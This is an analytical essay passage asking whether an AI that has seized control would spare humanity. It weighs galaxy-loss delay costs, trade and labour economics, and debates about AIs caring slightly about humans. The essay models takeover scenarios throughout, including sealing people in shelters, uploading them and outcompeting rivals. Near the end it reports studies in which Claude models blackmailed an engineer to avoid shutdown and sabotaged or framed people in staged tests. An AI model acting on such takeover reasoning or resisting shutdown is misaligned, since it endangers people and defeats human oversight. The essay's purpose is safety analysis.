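For an AI choosing whether to scan everyone, move them off Earth, keep part of the planet livable or leave most of it alone, the main consideration would be how long each option would take. Space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of range, so a civilisation that planned to settle them would lose some by delaying. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that the loss each year is only "about one part in five billion".

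The calculation behind that figure is short. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, finds that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

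$$\frac{3\times1}{16.5\times10^{9}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10},$$

or one part in about five billion. That is three whole galaxies a year and thousands of stars every second. The proportion is much the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% of the speed of light upward. It does assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it didn't, waiting would cost less.

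Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but a star like the Sun uses only about one part in 75 billion of its hydrogen each year. This adds less than a tenth to what the AI loses by waiting.

Ord's rate lets us compare estimates in different units. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that preserving Earth would use up less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might use up about a trillionth. A share of the planets' mass can't be compared directly with either figure, because an AI that reaches other galaxies will end up with far more than the planets. The table therefore converts mass into delay, assuming, as before, that the AI needs 30 years to turn the planets into spaceships and can't leave until it has finished.

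| What the AI does | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up the mass of everyone's upload hardware | 0.2 nanoseconds | $10^{-27}$ |
| Gives up the mass of a space station for everyone | 0.2 milliseconds | $10^{-21}$ |
| Keeps people only as uploads (Greenblatt's guess) | 2 days | $10^{-12}$ |
| Slows down for a month to keep Earth livable | 1 month | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
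| Slows down for a year | 1 year | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
| Preserves Earth at the limit of Greenblatt's estimate | 5 years | $10^{-9}$ |

Light travels 60 km in 0.2 milliseconds. The distance is sometimes given as 150 km, but light takes 0.5 milliseconds to travel that far. At Ord's rate, a delay of 0.2 milliseconds means losing roughly one star.

The first two rows show that the material matters little. Greenblatt's guess for uploads is equivalent to a two-day delay, presumably because scanning eight billion people would tie up machines early in the expansion, when the AI could least spare them. Building the space station would also tie up machines, so the actual loss would depend on when the AI built it. The table also shows that a billionth is a generous limit. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose at most about a sixtieth of a billionth from the delay of under a month that Greenblatt expects.

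An AI that stayed off Earth and built only from other planets and asteroids might lose more time. One rough guess is a year, give or take a factor of ten, which would mean losing between $2\times10^{-11}$ and $2\times10^{-9}$ of the reachable galaxies. For comparison, Yudkowsky estimated that the AI would give up $4.5\times10^{-10}$ of its income by letting Earth keep its sunlight.

All these shares are minute, but they are large in absolute terms. An AI that delayed by a month would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. If it valued each star equally, and all of humanity at less than one star, it would not wait even a second to spare humanity.

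Some people reject the whole range of estimates. They think the AI would lose a non-trivial share of the future by leaving Earth untouched, because it would have to start its expansion from a planet that it couldn't turn into an ideal base. Delay alone can't account for a loss that large. By Ord's calculation, an AI would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of what it could reach, and no plausible effort to protect eight billion people would take that long.

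Their better argument is that delay is risky. During an extra year, somebody could build a rival AI, or an accident could destroy the first one before it had spread beyond one planet. If that year carried even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be 5,000 times greater than the loss of galaxies from the delay itself. Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked.

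The size of that risk would depend on how secure the AI was. An AI that had only just won a war might have good reason to hurry. One that controlled every chip factory and power station could assign several AI guards to each person, and they would use little energy compared with the humans and their farms. It could reduce the risk further by restricting where people lived and what they could build. An AI worried about rivals would therefore have a reason to put people in sealed shelters or upload them rather than leave them free on a preserved Earth, even if preserving Earth meant losing almost no galaxies.

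## Keeping humans for work or trade

Every arrangement so far uses some of the AI's resources, and people might make up for that by working. The usual argument for this relies on *comparative advantage*, a principle from the economist David Ricardo. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, so perhaps humans and a superintelligence could too.

### Hot dogs, buns and land

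Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, making them takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

Now suppose Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

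Labour is the only input in this example. Suppose instead that Sylvania also has land, and that Freedonia is strong enough to take it and work it. If the extra land cuts Freedonia's working time by a fraction $s$, and conquest costs $c$ hours when spread over the years that follow, then seizure beats trade whenever

$$26(1-s)+c<25.$$

If conquest is free, any saving above 1/26, or about 4%, makes it worthwhile for Freedonia. With a saving of 10%, Freedonia works 23.4 hours and the Sylvanians have nowhere to live.

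Sylvania could offer better terms by selling 20 hot dogs instead of 15 for the 30 buns. Freedonia would then work only 22 hours, and seizure would have to save more than 15% to be worthwhile. But Sylvania would be back to working 50 hours, so it would gain nothing from the trade.

In Ricardo's model, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains, each side can choose to be left alone, so neither has to accept terms that leave it worse off. When one side can conquer the other, the weaker side no longer has that choice, and the conqueror may take its land, its labour or both. The discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* makes the same point, and includes a dispute about whether European colonists traded much with Native Americans. The colonists did trade a lot, most famously for furs, but they still took the land.

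Trade protects people only if the AI gains more from what they produce than it would from taking the resources that keep them alive and putting those to their best other use, after subtracting the effort of taking them. The AI must also have no way to get the same product with fewer resources. Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to planning to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he can buy one elsewhere for less.

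One can estimate how hard this condition is to meet. If the fifth of a hectare that feeds one person were covered with solar panels, it would yield about 100 kW, enough for today's AI chips to perform roughly $10^{17}$ calculations a second. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ a second. The land that feeds one person could therefore already power the computing of between a tenth of a brain and ten brains.

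Raw computing power isn't the same as skill, and the AI would have to build the chips. It could also cut the power needed per person to about 12 kW by feeding people crops grown under lamps. But chips keep getting more efficient, while people's need for food stays the same.

### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The comparison is useful because people stopped keeping most horses even though they liked them and had worked with them for thousands of years.

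Official figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) put the number of American horses and mules at almost 26 million in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and under 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors caused this decline without having to be vastly better than the animals. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs.

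Slaughtered horses mostly became dog and cat food, rather than going to the glue factories Yudkowsky writes of. The number slaughtered for animal food equaled only 6% of the fall in the horse and mule population in 1940, and an average of about 40% of the annual fall from 1948 to 1958. Much of the decline presumably came from farmers not breeding replacements. An AI could shrink the human population in the same way, over a lifetime, just by no longer supporting families.

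Demand for horses rose for a long time before it fell. The historian Lowenstein explains in *The Obsolescence of the Horse* that some people feared canals, railways and even bicycles would make horses redundant. Railways did replace them over long distances, but also brought so much more traffic that people needed more horses for short trips. By about 1920, machines could do nearly everything a horse could, and economic growth no longer increased demand for horses. In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects human wages to follow a similar pattern, rising until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapsing. If so, strong demand for human workers in the early years of advanced AI would be weak evidence that the demand would last.

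American farms still had 3.6 million horses and ponies in 2012, about a seventh of the 1920 total, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Lowenstein's explanation is that people still value horses as pets, but not enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. This is a case of slight caring, since people no longer keep these horses for farm work.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AIs won't displace humans as machines displaced horses, because humans can specialise in whatever AIs do less well and will own the wealth that AIs create. Ownership is the more important difference, since horses never owned the farms they worked on. But after an AI takeover, people would own only what the AI allowed them to own.

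### Wages too low to buy food

Even if nobody seizes anything, people may be unable to live on what they earn. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from January 2025, Matthew Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of this within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett points out that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do but doesn't set a minimum for their pay.

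The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output $Y$:

$$Y=A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c},\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $W$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is $aY/L$. AIs that can do any job add to $L$. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, and $c$ is 0.1, the wage falls by half. Better technology could easily make up that loss. Barnett thinks it might do so for many years but not forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$.

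Food is a more immediate problem because it takes land. In the same model, the rent on a unit of land is $cY/W$, so

$$\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{rent}}=\frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{L}.$$

Technology and capital cancel out of the ratio of wages to land rents. If the labour force grows a thousandfold, a worker's wage will rent a thousandth as much land, however productive everyone has become. Suppose a worker earns $10,000 a year and farmland rents for $200 a hectare. The worker can rent 50 hectares, which is 250 times the land needed to feed one person. After eight doublings of the labour force, the wage would no longer rent enough land to feed the worker. If farming improved until 60 square metres could feed a person, that would take about thirteen doublings. Real economies won't follow the formula this neatly, but it shows how people could starve even while they have jobs and can afford more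 manufactured goods than ever.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about total wages. In his model, nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, and labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Yet workers as a group earn at least as much as before, because otherwise they could move to a zone without AI and carry on as they used to. This result depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that such a zone would have to compete with the AI economy for anything else in short supply, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. A resource-hungry AI that had taken over would compete very strongly for both.

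Other recent models differ on how far wages would fall, and a collapse is plausible but far from certain. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that wages would drop to zero as AI replaces workers, but that doesn't follow from its formula, which treats human labour as a separate, indispensable input. Under that formula, wages would rise without limit as human workers became scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as the share of tasks that need a human approaches zero, provided AI makes the remaining work productive enough or capital grows fast enough.

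In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as investment returns. That is reasonable where courts enforce property rights. But after an AI takeover, shares and pensions would be worth something only if the AI chose to honour them.

### Ants, monkeys and bees

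People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this is because people can't explain the job or the payment to ants, and has little to do with how weak ants are. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive off pests or leave people's kitchens. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that it would work for about $5. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply to them.

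Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, but notes that they may become very powerful before then. Soares's reply concerns the later period, when a capable AI could turn the matter humans are made of into a better partner. Similarly, people would stop hiring ants at $5 a day if they could build tiny robots that did the same work for $1.

A person paid to pedal a generator at 75 W for eight hours produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours, about a quarter of the energy in a day's food. Solar panels on the land that grew the food would produce about 4,000 times as much electricity.

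Humans could always offer to get out of the AI's way. This would save the AI the trouble of removing them, but it would never give them more in return than the resources removal would take, which might be very little after a takeover. The AI would also have to trust people to keep the bargain. If even 1% of them responded with sabotage, the AI might prefer not to deal with humans at all.

Species of very different strength sometimes help each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves could easily eat the young monkeys but leave them alone, and they find rodents more easily near the herd. The monkeys may get some protection from other predators. People could wipe out honeybees but look after them because bees pollinate crops.

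Partnerships like those between wolves and monkeys, or people and bees, last because each side provides something the other can't get more easily elsewhere. A wolf can't build something that flushes out rodents better than a monkey does, and people have no cheap substitute for bees. Optimists infer that a powerful AI would probably find a similar arrangement with humans, since greater ability makes cooperation easier as well as killing. But greater ability also makes it easier to replace humans with something else that does the same work.

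Even while such a partnership lasts, the stronger side sets the terms. Beekeepers breed bees selectively, truck them around, take their honey and kill queens that perform badly. People also bred wolves into dogs to suit human needs. An AI that kept humans because they were useful would have the same reason to alter them, and might breed them to work more and want less.

### Workers until the robots are ready

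Just after a takeover, the AI might still need a lot of human labour. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Running day and night, the copies would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with a world workforce of about 3.7 billion. They might work much faster than people, but they would need robots to replace people in physical work. The world has roughly five million industrial robots, most of them arms fixed to a factory floor.

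If the number of robots doubled every year, it would reach 3.7 billion in about nine and a half years. Robots working around the clock could match humans' total working hours two years sooner. Human workers would speed this up, because building robots would be among the most useful jobs the AI could give them.

While it still depended on human workers, the AI would have a strong reason to keep most people alive. It would directly need only the people who ran mines, ports, power grids and chip factories, and the people who fed those workers. But killing everyone else would wreck supply chains and give the remaining workers a strong reason to sabotage the machines. This could protect billions of people for several years, with the protection weakening as robots took over each job.

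For jobs done on a computer, the change could come much sooner. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) defines the turning point as when replacing a worker's labour with AI costs no more than the worker's wage. An AI that could force people to work would instead compare the cost of replacing them with the cost of keeping them alive, which may be much lower than a wage. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of replacing a worker with AI would fall from a $10,000 wage to a $1,000 upkeep cost in about eleven months.

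### Humans as a source of information

An AI might also keep people to learn from them. *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence trying to learn as much as possible would preserve humanity, because no model of human society can capture all of it. The essay bases this claim on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. If a human life has no description much shorter than itself, the AI would have to watch that life to learn what happened in it.

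One reply is that the same reasoning would also give an AI that wanted every kind of knowledge a reason to turn people into computers that calculate pi, since nobody can learn more digits of pi without computing them. The essay's answer is that an advanced AI would find humans more interesting because they are more complex. Critics respond that an AI looking for interesting things could design better ones than those that already exist.

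The AI might still want to study humans, for example to predict other civilisations it might meet, but it would not need many of them. A random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common any trait is to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A random sample of about three million, fewer than one in 2,000 of the people now alive, would have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a trait found in one in a million.

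If an AI kept humans to study them, how long they survived would depend on what it wanted to know. If it wanted their memories, genes and brain structure, it would need them only until it had recorded these. If it used living people to check the accuracy of its simulations, it would need them until the simulations were good enough. An AI that wanted to see how human societies develop over centuries would have to keep some societies going for that long, perhaps in a sealed habitat whose inhabitants didn't know they were being watched.

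## An AI that cares slightly about humans

An AI *cares slightly* about humans if it prefers that they survive but would use only a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive. It would not need them to be useful, whereas an AI that keeps people for their labour, or to study them, has no reason to keep them once it finds a substitute. An AI that cares slightly could still seize power and take nearly everything else. But sparing humans would probably require less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually own, so a tiny share might be enough.

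Christiano argued, in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI would gain so little by killing people that almost any preference it had about them, for or against, would matter more than the resources. He added that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their wealth on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

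Christiano uses "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean caring a little about what existing weaker beings want. A kind person wants existing cows to get what they want, while someone who only likes how cows look might replace them with prettier ones. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to this kind of care if necessary. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine, Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness than humans.

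Messy minds help the argument. Suppose an AI's preferences consist of $n$ separate strands, each controlling an equal share of its resources, and each strand has a probability $p$ of being kind. If the strands are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If an AI has a million equal strands, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. A single kind strand would control a millionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times the billionth needed to spare humans. But if all the strands come from one source, and are kind or unkind together, the chance stays at one in a million. Having more strands also helps only up to a point, because each controls a smaller share of the resources. An AI with a trillion equal strands would need about a thousand kind ones to provide the same billionth.

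Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came out of a long series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. By Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky might give other evolved species about a 5% chance of turning out kind and trained AIs almost none. Christiano argues that if ten different things pushed humans towards kindness, it looks less like a fluke. He adds that AIs are also pushed towards kindness, since they learn from human writing and their developers reward them for treating people well.

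Yudkowsky's strongest argument seems to be that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness often lowers an AI's score, and the AI is smart enough to notice when this happens, training could remove the kindness. Christiano accepts this, but only for training in which kindness is a handicap, which might include training an AI to make as much money as possible.

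Competition between AIs could have the same effect later. If two AIs have industries that double every year, and one gives up a millionth of its growth rate for the sake of people, it will be only 0.002% smaller than its rival after 30 years. An AI that instead stops for a month to get people to safety ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't, which could be decisive in a close contest.

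### Is a little care easier than a lot?

Soares replies to Christiano that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means caring that lasts after the AI has become enormously capable and has thought hard about what it wants. To care in that way, an AI needs a goal that picks out humans and what is good for them. If developers knew how to give it that goal, they could presumably make the goal stronger too, and most of the work of alignment would be finished.

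A critic of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made the same point to Greenblatt, calling respect for the preferences of existing beings a very narrow target. Greenblatt replied that humans have some of that respect even though the target was just as narrow for them, and that AIs would be reasonably likely to acquire a little without serious effort beyond commercially profitable alignment work. The critic objected to generalising from one example, and asked whether alignment wouldn't be fairly easy if Greenblatt were right, since developers would only have to amplify what was already there.

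A slight preference for sparing humans probably wouldn't be easy to strengthen. Developers can't easily strengthen a preference they can't find, and one with a weight of a billionth could exist alongside much stronger ones that nobody wanted. Soares argues convincingly that it would be hard to install a precise form of care on purpose, but that is weaker evidence against AIs picking up a rough form by accident, which Christiano expects. Soares gave some ground in a separate exchange with Christiano, moving somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them instead of killing them.

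### Peaches, apples and galaxies

An AI can prefer that humans survive and still never act on that preference. Another critic of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought Greenblatt had moved from "slight caring" to "a slight share of the resources" without justifying the step. Suppose the AI has to give up one galaxy to preserve Earth. That may be less than a billionth of the galaxies within reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for other things.

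The critic's example was a shopper who values a peach at \$5 and an apple at \$0.05. This shopper likes apples 1% as much as peaches but doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. If both cost a dollar, the shopper with $M$ dollars chooses $x$ peaches and $y$ apples to maximise

$$5x+0.05y,\qquad x+y=M,$$

and the answer is $y=0$ however large $M$ becomes. A mild taste for variety might not help either, because someone whose tenth-favourite fruit is apples could be satisfied with the top five.

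Compare a shopper who gets less and less from each additional piece of the same fruit, and who maximises

$$0.99\ln x+0.01\ln y,\qquad x+y=M.$$

The shopper does best when spending another dollar on either fruit adds the same value, so $0.99/x=0.01/y$ and $y=0.01M$. This shopper buys one apple with \$100 and a hundred with \$10,000. Someone who follows a rule of spending 1% on apples would buy the same number.

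Let $G$ be the number of galaxies an AI can reach and $c$ the number it loses by sparing humans. An AI with an *absolute* preference values human survival as much as a fixed number of galaxies, $h$, and spares people if $h>c$. An AI with a *fractional* preference would give up as much as a share $w$ of the galaxies it can reach, and spares people if $wG>c$. The table shows the longest delay each would accept at Ord's rate of loss, about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. In the last column, the AI can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies but loses the same share of them each year.

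| The AI's preference | 20 billion galaxies in reach | 20 million galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is worth one star | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Humanity is worth a thousandth of a galaxy | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Humanity is worth a whole galaxy | 4 months | about 300 years |
| Sets aside a trillionth for humanity | 2 days | 2 days |
| Sets aside a billionth for humanity | about 7 years | about 7 years |

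An AI that valued humanity as highly as a hundred million stars, a thousandth of a galaxy, would hardly seem callous, but it would refuse to wait the month that keeping Earth livable might take, because the delay would lose it more stars than that. In a smaller universe it would lose fewer stars by waiting, so it would agree. People's survival therefore depends partly on the size of the universe if the AI's preference is absolute, but not if it is fractional.

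Greenblatt answered that the argument had never relied on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. Greenblatt used "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and would call the shopper's feeling about apples a slight preference. Greenblatt agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans, since it would see them as just happening to use the matter first. But people don't generally think like that. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

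This clears up what the two sides mean but leaves open which kind of preference an AI would have. The critic thought fractional caring a good description of people, and of parliaments in which each faction gets a share of the budget, but a poor fit for AIs trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards an AI for getting results. Another critic called it a kind of blindness to scale that a superintelligence would probably lack, because the same blindness would make it worse at many other things. Greenblatt replied that an AI's preferences might well not grow in proportion to its resources, and might also concern more than the final arrangement of matter. (More recently, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs care enough of their own accord at around 35%.)

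Counting computation makes the absolute cost of people look enormous. One commenter took $10^{35}$ operations per second per kilogram as a plausible lower bound on what advanced computers could do, and assumed that a comfortable life takes 100 times a person's body weight in equipment and supplies. At 80 kg a person, one second of one human life then displaces about

$$100\times80\times10^{35}\approx10^{39}$$

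operations, which the commenter put at three billion years of work for every computer in existence. An AI that cares about each operation would not keep anyone in the flesh for long. But even at 8,000 kg each, 8.3 billion people would tie up less than three parts in a hundred trillion of the planets' mass, so an AI that thinks in shares would barely notice.

The peaches critic also pointed out that sparing Earth takes a plan with many steps. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat randomly but is more likely to pick options it values more. If it would choose to preserve Earth one time in a thousand when making a single quick choice, a project that needs it to make the same choice three times would succeed one time in a billion. This would matter if the AI were erratic, or if its preference were weak and affected what it says when asked more than what it does over years. An AI that makes a plan once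 and sticks to it would not have this problem.

If a slight concern for humans could influence what an AI does, its other slight preferences could too. An AI might slightly want to maximise Earth's economic output, or to fill the planet with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Such wishes would take just as few resources to satisfy, and satisfying some of them would kill people. Greenblatt accepts this possibility, though such an AI could still keep people in a shelter. Whether it would do so depends, again, on its slight preference for humans.

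### Pandas, earwigs and edited humans

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 reply grants the slight caring for the sake of argument and asks what people would get from it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one of the online resources to their book, they suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and gives it a millionth or a billionth of the universe. They doubt that AIs would acquire preferences this way, which they think may be a human quirk related to peer pressure. But even then they expect the hope to fail, because an AI could satisfy such a preference in a great many ways:

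- It grants every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity to end.
- It keeps people apart so they can't hurt one another, and most of them ruin their own minds or lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals as people, more or less equally, and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.
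- It scans everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and leaves them there, and whoever first learns to control that world rules it until the stars burn out.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They argue that a mind that lacks one human value but has the rest is different from a mind that holds all of them weakly. An AI that shared every human value except a liking for novelty might give people the same perfect day, repeated forever.

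People protect the parts of nature they like, which weakens the hope that AIs will protect humans as humans protect nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy...?*, another of the book's online resources, points to the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which died out with far less public concern than pandas attract. Many people would gladly wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With good enough technology, people might well edit the flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that the flies numbed their victims first or laid their eggs in plants. An AI with similar instincts might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find those flies, and produce humans who no longer felt lonely or no longer had music.

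Soares had made a related point to Christiano using fish. Soares might pay \$5 for every fish to have what it wants, but not if the same \$5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. The danger here is that an AI would spend the resources it had set aside for people on an improved version of humanity, not that it would rather have another galaxy. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly human, but doesn't count replacement by an optimised copy as survival. A plush toy can sometimes satisfy a person's wish for a pet, and something that takes fewer resources than humans might satisfy an AI's wish for them just as easily.

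The conservation comparison is a strong objection to Christiano's argument if the AI likes having humans around, but a much weaker one if it cares what they want. The fly-editors are acting on their own tastes. Unlike the flies, people can tell an AI what they think of its plans. Christiano expects that an ordinary person trying to help some creatures would try something else on learning that they hated the help. That seems right about people who want to help, and it is required by Christiano's definition of kindness, which concerns what existing beings want.

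Soares answered that people's preferences aren't very consistent, and that a person can agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. An AI that granted teenagers permanent wishes would do a lot of damage even if it respected every preference they expressed. Christiano replied that avoiding killing everyone doesn't require solving this problem, and that respecting what someone wants usually includes respecting their wish to run their own life. Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether people survive, but it is much harder to say whether they would like the result.

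An AI that only wanted human minds to exist somewhere could also store everyone's scans and never run them, which for those people would be hard to distinguish from death. Greenblatt thinks that once the scans existed, running them would take so few resources that any motive to do so would be enough.

### Respect for what already exists

An AI might also leave people alone without caring especially about them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI could have non-coercion as one of its aims, and so let existing beings keep some control over their own affairs because they were there first, even though it could make something far better out of the same matter. The essay compares this to physics. Human beings obey physical laws in every detail, yet nobody thinks those laws override their choices.

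The essay's main example is an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If humans came across one and could safely keep it going with very few resources, they probably wouldn't let it die out or treat it badly, even if they weren't fond of octopuses. The essay argues that learning from human writing, or partly successful alignment work, might leave AIs with the same attitude to humanity. People would then survive comfortably but permanently lose nearly all of the universe to the AIs.

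Respect for boundaries would address several of the problems above. An AI that had it would not alter people to suit itself, and it would not spend the resources meant for humans on an improved copy of humanity, because its respect would be for the people who already exist. "Leave other beings alone" is also a simple idea that many different minds might arrive at, so an AI may be more likely to end up with it than with "make humans flourish".

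An AI that respected people's boundaries would still have a lot to decide, above all where a person's boundary lies. If it lies at the skin, the AI may not touch anyone but could take the sunlight and let people starve. A boundary around the whole planet isn't enough either, because sunlight and the infrared from a Dyson swarm both come from outside it. To keep people alive, the AI would have to count their surroundings as partly theirs, including the temperature and the harvests. It would then have to keep Earth livable, which takes more resources than keeping people in a shelter. And it couldn't leave people entirely alone, because they might build another superintelligence.

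One critic of the essay brought up indigenous peoples and the species that humans have exterminated, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do better. The reply was that humans have mostly failed other beings when saving them took a lot of resources or was hard to organise, and that a mature superintelligence would have neither problem. Another critic thought the balance very fragile, because AIs would let people die out if they valued them slightly less and would share power with them if they valued them slightly more.

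Humans may not respect boundaries as consistently as the octopus story suggests. One of Greenblatt's critics imagined a planet of conscious beings who sincerely want to build an AI that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. The critic predicted that a large faction of humanity would demand that somebody stop them by force. If so, human respect for other civilisations depends partly on what those civilisations are like, and an AI's respect might too.

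### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Everything so far concerns AIs that don't exist yet. Present models give some evidence on the narrower question of whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation appears in very different ones. If it doesn't, an AI that is kind in conversation may not be kind at all after a takeover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When working as agents in a fictional company, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in staged scenarios. The model's initial training had ended before the scenarios were published, so it couldn't have learned about them in advance.

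| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a human has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look very little like the test. They worked as well as the closely matched examples, with a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, where direct training on cases like the test had made little difference. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account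 of how Claude should behave and why), the rate went back up to 19%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. When they trained a smaller model the same way, the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning.

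Other results suggest that the values may belong to a character more than to the system playing it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Models also answered questions about what "Claude" believes differently from questions about what "you" believe, and this difference was still present in the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a superintelligence stopped thinking of itself as Claude, it might not keep Claude's values.

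Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But that December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell why they behave well.

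These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to situations very different from the training itself, though their own weaker methods don't. Finding the difference took them a lot of trial and error. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most models of the time pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

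The results modestly support Christiano's view as applied to a superintelligence. They make it harder to believe that training on human text and human approval leaves an AI with no concern for humans, and his view requires only slight concern. But a 4.7-fold difference in size is small compared with the gap between these models and an AI that can take planets apart. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and that aligning superintelligent models is an unsolved problem. No one has tested what happens to a model's values when it can redesign itself.

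The tests also suit this debate poorly because they measure whether a model will refuse to harm someone when it has a strong motive to. Slight caring would almost never outweigh such a motive. A model that blackmails an engineer to save itself might still give up a billionth of the universe's resources to keep people alive. Nor does a model show that it cares about humans by never blackmailing anyone, since it might be following a rule about workplace conduct and have no view on whether humans should exist.

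## Payment from simulators, aliens or distant AIs

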